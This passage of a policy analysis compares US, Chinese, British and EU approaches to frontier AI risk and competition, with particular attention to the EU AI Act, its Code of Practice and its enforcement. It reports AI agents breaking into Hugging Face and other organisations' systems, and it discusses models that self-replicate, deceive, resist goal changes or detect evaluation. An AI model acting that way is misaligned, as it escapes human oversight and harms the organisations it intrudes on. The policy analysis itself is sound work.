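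Britain's warnings are also weaker evidence than similar words from Washington or Beijing would be, because Britain has less to gain at the frontier and so gives up less by urging caution. It has slightly under 1 percent of the world's people, so its share s of a global loss is about 0.008. If it stood to gain 100 billion dollars from a risky step, an invented figure, it would be in its interest to hold back once the expected global loss passed 12.5 trillion. The American government in the earlier example, with 1 trillion to gain, would not hold back until the expected loss passed 25 trillion.

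A frontier AI law would be a stronger sign, because Britain would risk developers withholding models from AISI or from British customers. Its reach would also be limited, because Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain but cannot easily inspect one that a company uses only inside its own laboratory in California. AISI's directors now see much of the danger in such internal use. The European Union has more than six times as many people, and so has more bargaining power.

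## How does the European Union combine binding rules on systemic risk with its drive to compete?

The European Union has turned part of the Bletchley Declaration into law. Since August 2025, any company that offers one of the most capable models in the EU, wherever it is based, has had to look for severe risks and reduce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been raising money and simplifying rules to help European companies catch up with American and Chinese ones.

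### What the AI Act counts as a severe risk

The AI Act took effect in stages from 1 August 2024. Under Article 1, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, the Act aims both to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and support innovation, and to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, which is close to the Bletchley signatories' definition of frontier AI. It defines a "systemic risk" as one that is specific to such capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that companies build on one model. The impact can come from a model's wide reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security,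 fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The EU's definition of systemic risk covers far more than catastrophe. A model that treated millions of job applicants unfairly could qualify. But lawmakers clearly had graver dangers in mind too. *Recital 110*, a passage that explains the law without creating duties, gives a long list of examples, including weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last phrase comes from the Bletchley Declaration, and lawmakers credited "international approaches" for the list.

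The largest event the recital describes is a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", and neither the recital nor the definition contains the word "catastrophic". This low threshold has a practical advantage, because a regulator who fears that a model could help someone poison one city's water does not have to prove that the model threatens civilisation.

A model's abilities are hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers used computing power as a stand-in. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. A cluster performing 10^20 operations a second would pass the EU threshold in about 28 hours. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and must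 adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission said in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that only "a handful of companies" made such models. The EU has no equivalent of Biden's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Providers of these models have four extra duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

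- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level" that may come from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The phrase "at Union level" limits the second duty to harm in Europe, but the duty still changes the earlier calculation. In that example, the American government, with a share of 0.04, held back only when the expected global loss passed 25 trillion dollars. The EU has about 5.5 percent of the world's people. If American developers also had to give full weight to European losses, the combined share would be 0.095 and the switching point would fall to about 10.5 trillion dollars.

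### The Code of Practice and its four risks

The Act's duties are too general for an engineer to follow. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that supplies the detail, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but the Act's duties are binding, and a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies.

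In the safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory with a model in this class must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, which they define as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
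- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists causes of loss of control such as deception, self-replication, resistance to changed goals, power-seeking and "self-reasoning", which includes a model's ability to reason about itself and to know when someone is evaluating it. Self-reasoning is easier to test for than the self-awareness in China's Framework 2.0. The Code also calls for companies to guard against models as they would against disloyal employees, since a model might copy itself out of its developer's systems or sabotage its developer's work.

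For each of the four risks, a company defines measurable tiers of ability, including at least one its model has not yet reached. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company may go ahead with development, sale or use only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the risk, and where necessary hold back, restrict or recall the model.

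Suppose a company bases its tiers for self-copying on the four component tasks that Britain's AI Security Institute tests. A model reaches the first tier if it can do two of the tasks, the second if it can do all four separately, and the third if it can do the full sequence unaided. The company has said it will not release a third-tier model without new safeguards. Its latest model does all four tasks separately but fails the full sequence. Since tests often miss what a model can do with better tools, the safety margin might require the company to treat it as a third-tier model and delay the release.

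The ministers at Seoul wanted governments to agree on thresholds like these, but governments never did. The EU has attached consequences to crossing a threshold but lets each company set its own. A company in a hurry has an incentive to set its thresholds high, and two competitors could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. The main check is disclosure. Signatories give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework and a report on each model that justifies the decision to proceed and includes all relevant test results. They must normally also bring in independent evaluators, but may proceed without them if an early search finds nobody qualified.

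If a model copied itself to another machine during a test, as in the recurring example, a signatory that wanted to sell the model would have to include the result in its report to the AI Office. The American and Chinese texts now in force do not require this.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have signed the European Commission's AI Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI, as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

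### The AI Office starts asking questions

For a year the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above 500 million euros. A company with a turnover of 50 billion euros would risk a fine of at most 1.5 billion, which it might accept as the price of an early release. A recall would be harder to accept because the company would lose the European part of its gain from the release.

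The European Commission calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice", and some campaigners feared that it would be the only one. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported on a letter in which researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had met the Hugging Face break-in with "silence".

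The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, a copyright matter with little bearing on catastrophic risk.

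In Dublin in October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, spoke about the safety requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests went to OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic over a model that had entered three outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had found that the documents both companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control."

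Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, so the Act may not yet cover an agent that escapes during an internal test. But Article 55 also applies to risks that arise from a model's "development", and once a company sells a model in Europe it has to account for that stage too. The Act would be hardest to apply to a model that its developer never sells. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute expect companies to keep some of their best models for themselves, and European law may have little power over those.

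The AI Office is also small. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before the new powers began. The British institute has more than 100 employees but no legal power to demand a model. A study by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those facilities are ready, it will depend heavily on evidence the companies produce.

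### Four plans for catching up

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made much of the economic argument for the EU's drive to compete in *The Future of European Competitiveness*, his September 2024 report for the Commission. He warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in innovation and called for 750 to 800 billion euros of extra investment a year. He also criticised the AI Act for adding requirements for models above a computing threshold that some leading models had already passed. The threshold is meant to catch leading models, but his broader complaint was that Europe regulates new technologies before it has companies able to lead in them.

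Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI at the Paris summit in February 2025. It aims to raise 200 billion euros, mostly from private investors, and includes a 20 billion euro fund for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The AI Continent Action Plan followed in April, with measures on computing, data, skills, adoption and simpler rules. The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 aims mainly to get companies and public bodies to use AI, in sectors from health care to defence, and to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

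None of these four documents cites catastrophic harm from AI as a reason for action. The table applies the five reading questions to them and to the AI Act.

| Text | Stated aim | Severe harms from AI | Who causes and suffers them | What it makes binding | What it asks of or offers to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, with the Code | Uptake and innovation with protection | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Malicious users and the models themselves; people in the EU | Duties on model providers | The same duties for companies from any country |
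| Draghi report | Close the innovation gap | None | Not addressed | Nothing | Nothing; rivals are a yardstick |
| InvestAI | Make Europe a leader in AI | None | Not addressed | Nothing | Nothing specific |
| AI Continent Action Plan | The same, through computing, data and skills | None | Not addressed | Nothing | Competes for foreign researchers |
| Apply AI Strategy | Wider use of AI | None | Not addressed | Nothing | Less reliance on foreign suppliers |

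These omissions are weaker evidence of indifference than similar ones in the American Action Plan, because the EU had already addressed severe risk in a statute that remained in force. The plans do show that leaders' attention was on competing. They also affected how the European Commission treats the statute, as when it cited the EU's Action Plan and the Apply AI Strategy, in its proposal to amend the Act, as the basis for a "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly" implementation.

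### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Commission's November 2025 proposal became the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The Commission said it made the proposal because companies and others had reported practical difficulties during consultations in 2025.

The delays apply to "high-risk" AI, which is a separate category from systemic risk. A system is high-risk if people use it for a sensitive purpose, such as sorting job applications, regardless of how powerful it is. A frontier model is therefore not automatically high-risk. The duties for stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices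 moved to 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus left the rules for the most capable models unchanged. The Commission's current text of Article 51, which marks every passage the Omnibus changed, shows no changes. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide that records 11 changes, found that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force, and the duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and banned AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

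One delay does affect rules on severe harm, giving operators of AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or water supply, sixteen more months before their duties begin. For the most part, though, the EU gave businesses relief from rules on everyday harms and kept the rules on extreme ones. Kyle made a similar choice when he renamed the British institute.

### Is Europe the only power to bind itself?

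Among the four powers compared here, only the EU has a general law that requires developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of their models. The US government's strictest measure, the letter to Anthropic, concerned foreign access, and China's binding rules mainly require testing for forbidden political content.

But the claim is too strong if it is applied to every government. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, list California's Senate Bill 53 beside the European Code among recent frameworks that address loss of control and oblige developers to assess and reduce it. Several of the leading laboratories are in California, so its law applies where much of the danger could begin. However, Trump's December 2025 order set out to challenge state laws of this sort, whereas a US president cannot revoke the AI Act.

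The phrase "bind itself" is also misleading because the Act places duties on companies, most of them American, and exempts AI that governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes. European governments have not promised to limit their own armed forces' use of AI or to stop a European laboratory that is about to take the lead.

### Who pays for the rules

If the leading models come from abroad, the burden of Europe's restraint may fall mostly on foreign companies. The law's design gives this claim some support. It places the heaviest duties on a few developers, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that modify an existing model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. A German factory that adapts an American model for its own use will seldom have to comply with the rules for providers.

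Restraint can also be in Europe's own interest. In the invented example with an expected global loss of 10 trillion dollars, Europeans would bear about 550 billion of it, so blocking the model would make sense if that removed the danger and Europe gave up less than 550 billion. If the developer kept using the model in California and only a tenth of the danger disappeared, the break-even point would fall to 55 billion. European restraint is therefore worth much more when a company makes its model safer everywhere to keep its European customers.

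Critics reply that European businesses still lose out if a developer delays a model in Europe or withholds it while competitors elsewhere use it. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, the company's comments on the Code's first draft, argued that smaller developers lose too. It said the draft focused on "remote and unlikely hazards" with little agreed evidence behind them, which made it especially damaging to small and distributed teams, and neglected the ordinary harm from immature products used on a huge scale. In 2026 the company itself became the victim of runaway agents, so at least one of those hazards was less remote than it had seemed. Its point about small teams still stands, although the final Code lets smaller companies report in less detail.

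Enforcement could also provoke trade retaliation. Soares reported that after the Commission announced an 890 million euro fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". If the Commission expects tariffs in return, it may hesitate to recall an American model, even one it considers dangerous.

The rules will burden European developers more if the investment plans succeed. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips could perform roughly 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach the Act's systemic-risk threshold in little more than a day. A European company that used it to train a frontier model would have to meet the same duties as OpenAI, and might have to delay a product that European leaders had spent years trying to create.

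## Can the balance be measured in words and in money?

A close reading of official texts depends on what the reader chooses to notice. Several research teams have tried to reduce this problem by sorting AI strategies into fixed categories, sometimes hundreds of documents at a time, and counting the results. The counts consistently show that almost every government wants to lead in AI and that few official texts discuss loss of control in detail. They are much less useful for working out what a government would do when leading and safety conflict. Budget comparisons have a similar weakness, because some of the most important decisions cost taxpayers almost nothing.

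### Almost every strategy aims to lead

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), the broadest of these studies, covers 74 national strategies published between 2017 and 2025, and three regional ones. Faveri and Bhasin drew their categories from the texts and recorded whether each category was present in each strategy, with a supporting passage when it was. The category "Become an AI leader" is present in 59 of the 74 national strategies, "Ethical AI use" in 68, and national security as a goal in only 15. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) reports higher figures for ambition, with economic competitiveness in 95 percent of strategies and scientific leadership in 90 percent.

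These figures mix very different ambitions. Faveri and Bhasin's collection includes Kenya's 2025 strategy, which aims to make the country Africa's leading AI hub. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of African strategies, found that all treat AI as a route to development and that their attention to safety is uneven and focused mostly on near-term harms. Kenya could achieve its aim without building a frontier model or alarming a rival into speeding up its own AI development. The same can't be said of an American plan for "global dominance", though both would count as wanting to lead.

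The agreement on ethics is also weaker than it looks, because the passages behind it mostly concern privacy, transparency and trust. A strategy can therefore score a 1 without mentioning catastrophe. Fewer than 30 of the strategies encourage public consultation or concentrate on legislation. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", meaning ethical language with little substance.

Faveri and Bhasin's results also depend on their choice of texts. They included only documents that are strictly about AI, cover a whole country and are available in English. China's Five-Year Plan does not qualify because it covers the whole economy, although it is one of the best sources on Beijing's ambitions. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that national security may be rare in their results because governments deal with it in separate defence documents.

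### How AGORA labels a risk

Georgetown's AGORA archive collects AI laws, regulations and standards, mostly American. Its annotators divide a document into segments and decide which of 77 tags apply, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. The tags fall into five groups: risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance, and areas of application. A risk factor is a property that makes a system more likely to do damage, such as bias or poor security, and a harm is the damage itself. AGORA's staff adapted the risk tags from voluntary risk guidance by NIST, the American standards agency.

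Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, checked their method by having two separate pairs of annotators tag the same 21 documents. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 overall, where 1 is perfect, but it ranged from 0.43 to 1 for individual tags, so some labels depend heavily on who applied them. The tags also don't record the scale of harm. The tag for harm to physical health, which covers death and injury, applies whether a law is about one misdiagnosed patient or a worldwide epidemic.

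AGORA's entry for Biden's 2023 order, published in the Federal Register, lists nine risk factors and 22 governance strategies. Its entry for the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists 14 strategies, one incentive and no risk factors. Zero is too low, because the plan does cover weapons tests and models whose behaviour is hard to predict, so the counts are not a reliable measure of the change between the two administrations. A second editor had not yet reviewed either set of tags.

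Annotators also consider only operative text, the parts of a document with practical effect, and ignore preambles. This is sensible for a database of legal duties, but a bad way to find out how governments describe a race. AGORA's copy of the Action Plan omits the introduction, which contains both the phrase "race to achieve global dominance" and a promise to be vigilant about unforeseen risks.

### Counting 684 American documents

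Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate about 1,000 AGORA documents against a list of 24 risks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 684 federal documents, dated from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. A document scores 1 on a risk it does not mention, 2 on a risk it mentions briefly, and 3 if it describes specific measures against the risk, usually in at least a paragraph. The table gives the results for six of the risks.

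| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of the 684 | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Risks from many AI agents interacting | 9 | 1% | 1 |

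American officials and legislators have thus written about misuse roughly three times as often as about AI with goals of its own, which fits the close reading of the orders and plans. Only ten documents in six years proposed detailed measures on AI with goals of its own. The last row is already out of date, because the collection ends months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

In the second row, Hung and colleagues treat competitive dynamics as a risk closely tied to the safety of AI systems, and a document is supposed to count only if it addresses that risk. A bill that only urges Americans to beat China should not qualify. The language model may not always have made that distinction, since the MIT researchers found that it tended to mark a risk as covered whenever a text contained language about governance. They chose the model after comparing several with human reviewers on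 only six documents.

This kind of error distorts the counts for rare categories most. If the model wrongly flagged 3 percent of the 684 documents for each risk, a rate invented for illustration, it would add about 20 false mentions to every count. Those would hardly change the 332 in the first row, but they would make up more than half of the 38 documents on AI with its own goals, the category closest to loss of control.

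Every document also counts equally, even though the collection includes bills that never became law and an entry on a fellowship in flood forecasting. AGORA's staff divide the annual defence authorisation act into many separate documents, which probably helps explain why national security appears in 415 of the 684 documents.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) uses a scale that gives more credit to binding rules. A risk scores 0 if a document omits it and 3 if the document's rules on it are backed by enforcement. The average across 21 instruments and 29 risks was 0.64. This scale comes closer to measuring what a government will require, but one author assigned the scores, and a simple average lets strong rules on a minor harm offset the omission of a catastrophic one.

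### "Security" and *anquan*

Word counts can mislead because governments use "security" to mean protection from a rival or protection from the technology. Biden's 2023 definition of a dangerous model treated the model itself as the threat to security, while most of the security work in the Action Plan is about adversaries. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025 while its research on models that copy themselves grew, so a word count would wrongly suggest that its research had moved away from safety.

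The two meanings can also merge in an argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* argues that American policymakers conflate leadership in AI with national security, which gives them "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". On that view, a speech could mention security throughout and be entirely about leading in AI.

Word counts are also unreliable for Chinese texts, because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security" and the translator has to choose. If a Chinese plan uses the word 20 times, one translator might write "safety" 15 times and "security" five times, and another might do the reverse. The count of "safety" would then be three times as high in the first translation, although the Chinese is identical.

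For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read 44 government and company documents in their original languages, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They coded 430 passages line by line and judged how far the two countries agreed on each risk. They found strong agreement on only two risks, poor reliability and a lack of transparency to users. Agreement on dangerous capabilities was moderate. The American documents discussed models that evade human control far more than the Chinese documents did.

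Even in the original language, how officials classify a danger affects the result. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested whether models would give out information on hazardous chemicals, but filed the test under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's officials wanted to know how much a model would help someone build a weapon beyond what the internet already offers. A researcher coding the documents could reasonably record both as concern about chemical weapons, yet a model that refuses to discuss chemistry might pass the Chinese test and still be very useful to an expert who got round its safeguards.

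The comparison is also already dated. Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, before China published the first version of its safety framework. Nine executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and an especially large number came from Biden's order, which has since been revoked. Repeating the study with texts from the second half of 2025 might well reverse the finding, because China's Framework 2.0 is far more explicit about loss of control than the American Action Plan.

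### Budgets and staff

The public spending figures come from different years and cover different things, so they may not be a better guide than words, even though a government cannot spend the same pound twice.

The British institute started with 50 million pounds a year, according to Singer and colleagues' study of its Chinese counterpart. The British institute's budget is about eight times CAISI's. On the national advantage side, the British plan of January 2025 sets its target for public computing power as a multiple of the existing supply, and the American Action Plan asks agencies to invest in automated laboratories and new manufacturing technologies without naming a sum. In China, the safety association had no visible budget in mid-2025, and the Five-Year Plan's target for research spending covers all of science.

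The European Union has figures for both sides. Agence Europe reported that the AI Office had 40 safety staff in mid-2026, and InvestAI's gigafactory fund, announced in February 2025, is 20 billion euros. If each safety official costs 200,000 euros a year, an invented but generous figure, together they cost 8 million a year. The fund comes to 500 times as much per year if it is spread over five years, and 250 times as much if it is spread over ten. If only a third of the fund is public money, the ten-year ratio drops to about 83.

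All three ratios are large, but none shows that Europe cares 83 or 500 times more about competing than about safety. Testing is cheap compared with building because a tester needs only a finished model, some computing time and a few skilled people. Buying testers a gigafactory's worth of chips would not make the tests much better. European law also makes developers pay for most of the evaluation, so the largest part of the cost of safety is not in the Commission's budget.

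Private capital distorts the investment side of the ratio. Most of InvestAI's money is meant to come from private investors, and American companies build their frontier models largely with their own and their investors' money. American AI development could therefore outpace Europe's even if the US government spent nothing on computing. A ratio of public safety spending to public investment would then make the United States look more cautious than Europe, only because its companies need less public money.

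It makes more sense to compare a testing body's size with the work it has to do. The group Pour Demain recommended 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models in Europe, four times the number who worked on safety in 2026. That is one group's estimate, but it concerns whether officials can do the job, which doesn't depend on the price of chips.

Budget figures also omit legal power. The AI Office's 40 safety officials can require a company to provide a model, while the British institute, with more than twice as many staff, can only request one. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic and Trump's revocation of the reporting duty each cost the US Treasury almost nothing. Yet they affected how much companies could gain from going ahead, or how much officials could learn about the danger, far more than a modest increase in a testing budget would.

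### Five questions, ten answers

The table applies the five reading questions to each government at different dates. A dagger (†) marks an entry that another careful reader could answer differently.

| Government and main texts | Stated aim | Severe harms named | Who causes and who suffers them | What is binding | Asked of or offered to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US, 2023**: Order 14110 | Lead, with safeguards as part of leading | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Malicious users and the models; mainly Americans † | Companies report training plans and test results | Safety principles for all, "including our competitors" |
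| **US, 2025**: Action Plan | Win the race; global dominance | Weapons, cyberattacks, engineered pathogens | Mostly adversaries and criminals; Americans | No safety duty on developers | Nothing offered; export controls |
| **US, late 2026**: Accord, Super Intelligence Force, talks with China | Keep winning, responsibly † | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that enter systems in unintended ways † | Malicious users and the models; Americans, and both powers in an incident † | No general safety duty on developers; chip licences | Dialogue and incident channel for China; tighter limits on its computing |
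| **China, 2023**: Global AI Governance Initiative | Shared development and equal rights to AI † | Misuse by terrorists and criminals; AI outside human control | Criminals and careless developers; all countries † | Tests for politically sensitive output, under separate rules | An end to exclusive groups and technology barriers; prudence with military AI |
| **China, 2025**: Global AI Governance Action Plan, Framework 2.0 | Shared benefits, with the UN as main channel | None in the plan; weapons and loss of control in the framework † | Extremists and AI itself; humanity | As in 2023; the framework is voluntary | Mutual recognition of safety tests |
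| **China, 2026**: Five-Year Plan, Xi's Shanghai speech | Lead or co-lead in more fields; share AI abroad † | Malicious use, loss of control | Malicious users and "inherent" risks; all countries † | No duty to test for loss of control | Stop overstretching national security; dialogue and incident channel with the US |
| **UK, 2023–24**: Bletchley papers, new institute | Lead on safety in order to gain the benefits | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Malicious users and the models; all countries | Nothing; companies agree to tests | A common declaration, with China included |
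| **UK, 2026**: October measures, Burnham's proposals | Growth, with people in control of AI † | Cyberattacks, loss of control | Attackers and escaped AI agents; Britain first, then everyone † | Nothing on frontier developers | A "Manchester Compact" through the G20 |
| **EU, 2023–24**: AI Act | Uptake and innovation with protection | Weapons, cyberattacks, problems of control | Malicious users and the models; people in the EU | Duties on developers, from August 2025 | The same duties for companies from any country |
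| **EU, 2026**: Code of Practice, Digital Omnibus, investment plans | Catch up while keeping the rules on the strongest models † | The same, plus manipulation | The same | The same duties, with fines and recalls since August 2026 | The same duties; less reliance on foreign suppliers |

The column on binding duties is the most reliable, because anyone can check it against the law. The "Who suffers" column is the least reliable, because most of these texts describe a danger without naming the victims, and the entries are inferences from each document's purpose and audience. An official could reasonably object that Biden's order was also meant to protect foreigners.

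Choosing which texts represent a government in a given year is also a judgement. In 2025 China's message to foreign governments and its guidance for its own developers contradicted each other on severe harms, and the table would look quite different with only one of them. For 2026 the table leaves out an action plan on AI ethics published on 17 July, the day of Xi's speech, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). That plan also calls for cooperation on risk management, so including it would make China look somewhat more concerned with shared rules and less with leading.

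The British and European aims for 2026 combine documents with different priorities, and a reader who gave more weight to spending would put growth first in both. The American entry on severe harms in late 2026 rests mainly on the voluntary White House Accord. If the table counted only the orders that direct American officials, that entry would cover only cyberattacks and omit the renewed concern about what models do on their own.

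## Why did the emphasis shift?

US and UK officials and Chinese diplomats wrote less about severe AI harms in 2025 than in 2023, then more again in the second half of 2026. The EU kept its rules on such harms but spent much of 2025 announcing plans to compete. Commentators usually say the 2025 shift came from new leaders, the shock of a Chinese model, company lobbying or a feeling that the warnings had been wrong. Each explanation implies an order of events, so it can be checked against the dates.

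### New leaders, old aims

A change of government explains much of what happened in Washington. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and National Law Review noted that Trump's revocation of it on his first day matched that promise. But Trump kept Biden's goal of beating China, while dropping most of the conditions attached to it. Biden said in his farewell address that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. He also warned that the technology could create new threats without safeguards, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts.

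Britain's change of government in 2024 does not explain its shift towards national advantage. Labour had promised binding rules for frontier developers, but within weeks of the election its ministers commissioned Matt Clifford's growth plan. Andy Burnham's arrival as prime minister in July 2026 does not explain the renewed emphasis on catastrophic risk either, since AI was not among his early priorities.

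The European Commission has had the same president, Ursula von der Leyen, since 2019. She asked Mario Draghi for his report on competitiveness in September 2023, three months before negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The European Union was therefore preparing to compete harder while it was still writing its safety rules. Xi Jinping has also led China throughout this period, but his government named fewer severe harms when addressing foreign audiences in 2025 than in 2023.

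### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, the model's low cost alarmed investors. CSET puts the one-day fall in Nvidia's share price at about 17 percent, and Meyer (2025) puts the total loss on American markets at more than 1 trillion dollars. Trump called it "a wake-up call for our industries". The race had begun earlier, however, as governments had already made most of the relevant decisions.

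| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Von der Leyen asks Draghi to report on competitiveness |
| July 2024 | Republicans promise to repeal Biden's order; British ministers commission the growth plan |
| 13 January 2025 | Starmer adopts the growth plan |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order; DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump makes "global AI dominance" official policy |
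| **27 January 2025** | **American technology shares fall sharply** |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks in Paris; von der Leyen announces InvestAI |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |

The Washington Times (2025) reported the revocation on 21 January and mentioned that a Chinese firm had just announced new gains. Close readers of the news could have known about R1 by then, but it came too late to influence an order that Trump had promised months earlier. His advisers later used it to justify the revocation. David Sacks said that DeepSeek's success reinforced the decision to revoke Biden's order, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025).

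The shock could equally have led to more government control. Mintz's *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda* (2025) said the shock called the administration's hands-off approach into question, and noted that Trump had since threatened tariffs on imported chips. In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley proposed to ban trade in AI technology with China and restrict joint research. The Internet Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025) criticised the bill as a threat to open-source software, and said existing export controls were already making Chinese companies more competitive.

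DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in the details of the July Action Plan. The White House wanted leading American open models and ordered tests of Chinese ones for Communist Party talking points. Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, said Chinese open models were by then ahead of American ones in both ability and use, and thought closing this gap should be the priority. R1's fame probably strengthened the case for American open models. That changed how Washington meant to compete, after Trump had already made dominance the goal.

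### Who gains from a race

American companies have used competition with China as an argument against regulation for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists many examples. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition could leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In its advice on Trump's Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules for training data.

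Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the fusion of economic and security goals a "critical asset" for American AI companies, because it brings them government support at home and possibly abroad.

Lobbying on this theme was already common when governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, so it cannot by itself explain a change in 2025. But the lobbyists' access did change. Several of Trump's AI officials came from technology investment or AI companies, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others each gave a million dollars to his inauguration fund. Companies also lobbied in California, where they warned that SB 1047, a bill on safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The industry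 did not always win, though, and a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that still binds frontier developers.

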